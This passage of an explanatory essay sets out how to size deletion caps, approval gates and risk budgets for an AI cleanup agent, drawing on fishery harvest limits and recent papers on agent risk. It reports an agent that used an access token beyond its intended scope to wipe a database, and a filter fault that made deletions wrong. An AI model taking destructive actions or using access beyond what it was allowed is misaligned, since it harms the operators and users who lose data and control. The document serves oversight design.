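So far, the example has treated mistakes as separate events, but a single fault can make every deletion wrong at once, as when the filter failed at Anthropic. If this happened on one day in 200, it would add only about 0.7 mistakes a day to the average, but on that day the agent could wrongly delete 139 workloads, which would take the staff two weeks to repair. Neither the margin nor the daily count of mistakes would prevent this.

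The company therefore needs an hourly cap based on the largest loss it can tolerate, whatever the error rate. It sets that loss at 10 workloads, which it can repair in a day. If hourly checks would reveal a fault of this kind and stop the agent, the cap can be 10 deletions in any 60 minutes. With checks four hours apart, the cap would have to be two an hour. The cap should cover the whole cluster, not each namespace separately.

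An hourly cap gives little protection while nobody is checking. At 10 deletions an hour, the agent could make 120 wrong deletions over an unattended 12-hour night. It should work only when the checks are running. In an eight-hour day, the hourly cap limits it to 80 deletions, which is below the daily cap of 139.

None of this is safe for irreversible deletions, so the agent gets no refilling allowance for them and needs a person's approval each time. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) proposes a system that records a destructive action as a proposal by default. If nobody answers a request, nothing is deleted.

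Approval is a weak check when people give it routinely. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention as the number of prompts grew. Suppose the cleanup agent asks to make five irreversible deletions a day and 2% of the requests are wrong. In the worst case, reviewers approve 93% of the wrong requests too, and the company permanently loses something about every 11 days. It would do better to make most deletions reversible by keeping a copy for a few days, so that reviewers see only a few requests a month.

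The approval rule also has to apply to every way the agent can delete something. In eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’*, the founder of PocketOS says the access token his company's agent found was meant for routine work, not for deleting databases. An approval step in the agent's own software would not have stopped a request sent directly to the cloud provider with that token.

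### Who may raise the cap

Anyone on call may lower the cap at once. Only the head of the repair team may raise it, because that team does the extra work if the cap is too high. Neither the agent nor the team that wants the cluster cleaned up can change it. As on the US West Coast, different people control the two parts of the margin. The engineers who run the tests set σ, and the company's managers choose the accepted chance, up to 10%.

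A month with few reported mistakes is not enough evidence to raise the cap, since people may be missing mistakes. The repair team needs random checks from several clusters over several months, and must recalculate both the typical error rate and σ. If the rate is still 2% and σ has fallen to 0.5, the daily cap can rise to 263. The hourly cap stays at 10 unless the checks become more frequent or the company can tolerate a larger loss. If the company switches to a new model or gives the agent new tools, the trial period starts again, because the old tests were done on a different agent.

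A cap should also shrink if nobody reviews it. Wetzel and Hamel (2019), in *Accounting for increased uncertainty in setting precautionary harvest limits from past assessments*, projected West Coast fish stocks ten years ahead and compared each main forecast with a more pessimistic one. The typical σ grew from 0.36 to 0.60, though it hardly changed for some stocks and more than tripled for Dover sole.

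Software changes faster than most fish stocks, so for every month that a review is overdue, the cleanup company raises σ by 7.5% of its starting value, which is the Pacific council's increase for a whole year. The monthly rate is a guess, and the company should replace it once it has seen how quickly its own estimates go out of date.

| Months overdue | σ | Daily cap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 139 |
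| 3 | 1.23 | 104 |
| 6 | 1.45 | 78 |
| 12 | 1.90 | 44 |

After a year without a review, the agent may only propose deletions, not carry them out. The cap falls this sharply because the company accepts only a 10% chance of exceeding its repair capacity. If it accepted a 45% chance, a year without a review would lower the cap only from 441 to 394.

Punt and colleagues recommend a schedule of formal reviews and a clause for exceptional circumstances, like the one in South Africa's fishing rules. For the cleanup agent, an error rate above 20% in the random checks could trigger an immediate review, because the company has not simulated higher rates.

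### What the caution costs

If the true error rate is 2%, the naive cap allows 490 correct deletions a day and the cap of 139 allows 136. The margin therefore blocks 354 useful deletions a day and prevents about seven mistakes, a ratio of 49 to one. The hourly cap blocks another 58 useful deletions if the agent works an eight-hour day. If the error rate is 20%, the margin and feedback together block only four useful deletions for each mistake they prevent. The company gives up more useful work per mistake prevented when the error rate is low, but it can't know the rate in advance.

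The company incurs these losses only if people abandon workloads faster than the hourly cap lets the agent delete them. If people abandon 70 a day, the agent can delete them all within the cap, and the caution costs nothing. If they abandon 300 a day, unneeded workloads pile up and the company pays to run them.

*Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026) measured a similar trade-off on exam questions that a group of models could answer or pass on. On the MMLU-Pro test, doubling the risk budget doubled the share of questions they answered, from 32.8% to 65.6%, and raised the share they answered wrongly from 0.7% to 3.2%. About 2% of the answers given under the smaller budget were wrong, compared with nearly 8% of the additional answers given under the larger one. If deletions follow the same pattern, an agent that starts with its safest cases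 will respond to a tighter limit by first giving up the deletions it is least sure about.

The company can also allow more useful deletions without accepting more risk. Better tests that reduce σ from 1 to 0.5 would allow about 120 more useful deletions a day under the daily cap. Doubling the repair team's capacity would double that cap at any level of uncertainty. Neither improvement would help unless the company also ran its checks more often or for longer hours, because the agent would still reach the hourly cap first.

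### Published methods that use measured error rates

Many published budgets for agents, such as the token limits that Ye and Tan propose, don't start from an error rate. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, in *The Irreversibility Budget*, come closer by deducting each action's likely unrecoverable loss from the budget. They propose estimating these deductions by replaying past records and comparing them with what the company recovered, but their simulation used the correct deductions instead of learning them.

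An operator who borrows another company's limit could be very far from the right one, because estimates made in one setting may be of little use in another. Chen also charges each action against a reserve, and measured how large the reserve had to be before agents could use half of their possible authority. Across four settings, including database changes and customer refunds, the required reserve ranged from 289 to 6,457 units, a 22-fold difference.

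A method for phone agents uses measured errors to decide which actions may go ahead. Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, train a model to score the risk of each action and then choose the highest cutoff that satisfies

(harmful test actions allowed + 1) / (number of test actions + 1) ≤ risk budget

With 999 test actions and a risk budget of 2%, the cutoff may let through at most 19 harmful actions. The expected rate of harmful actions in use then stays within 2%, as long as the new actions resemble the test actions. Blocked actions count as harmless in this rate, so if the system blocks half of all actions, up to 4% of those it allows could be harmful. In tests, the rate of needless interventions was 19.2% on risky tasks and 0.4% on ordinary ones.

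This method would suit the cleanup agent as an addition to the cap. It could lower the error rate by holding back the most doubtful deletions, but it doesn't limit how many deletions the agent makes. At an error rate of 2%, an agent that makes 5,000 deletions a day still makes 100 mistakes a day.

Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, does derive a number of attempts from measured rates. On each attempt, an agent may finish its task, stop safely, act outside its permitted scope or carry on. If e is the chance of acting outside its scope on one attempt, h is the chance that the run ends on that attempt for any reason, and ε is the tolerated chance over the whole run, then

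largest number of attempts = ln(1 − εh/e) / ln(1 − h), rounded down

If e is 0.1%, h is 5% and the operator tolerates a 1% chance, the agent may make 13 attempts. If the operator tolerates 2% or more, no limit is necessary, because the agent will usually finish or stop before it does anything out of scope. The formula assumes that the chances stay the same across attempts, which may not hold if the agent knows it is running out of them.

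The formula is also very sensitive to missed events. If the records include only half of the out-of-scope actions, the measured e is 0.05% and the formula allows 90 attempts instead of 13. The true chance of an out-of-scope action over those 90 attempts is almost 2%, twice what the operator meant to accept. Operators can't yet get these rates from published tests. Bouke examined 102 safety evaluations of agents and found none that reported all the data needed to estimate them.
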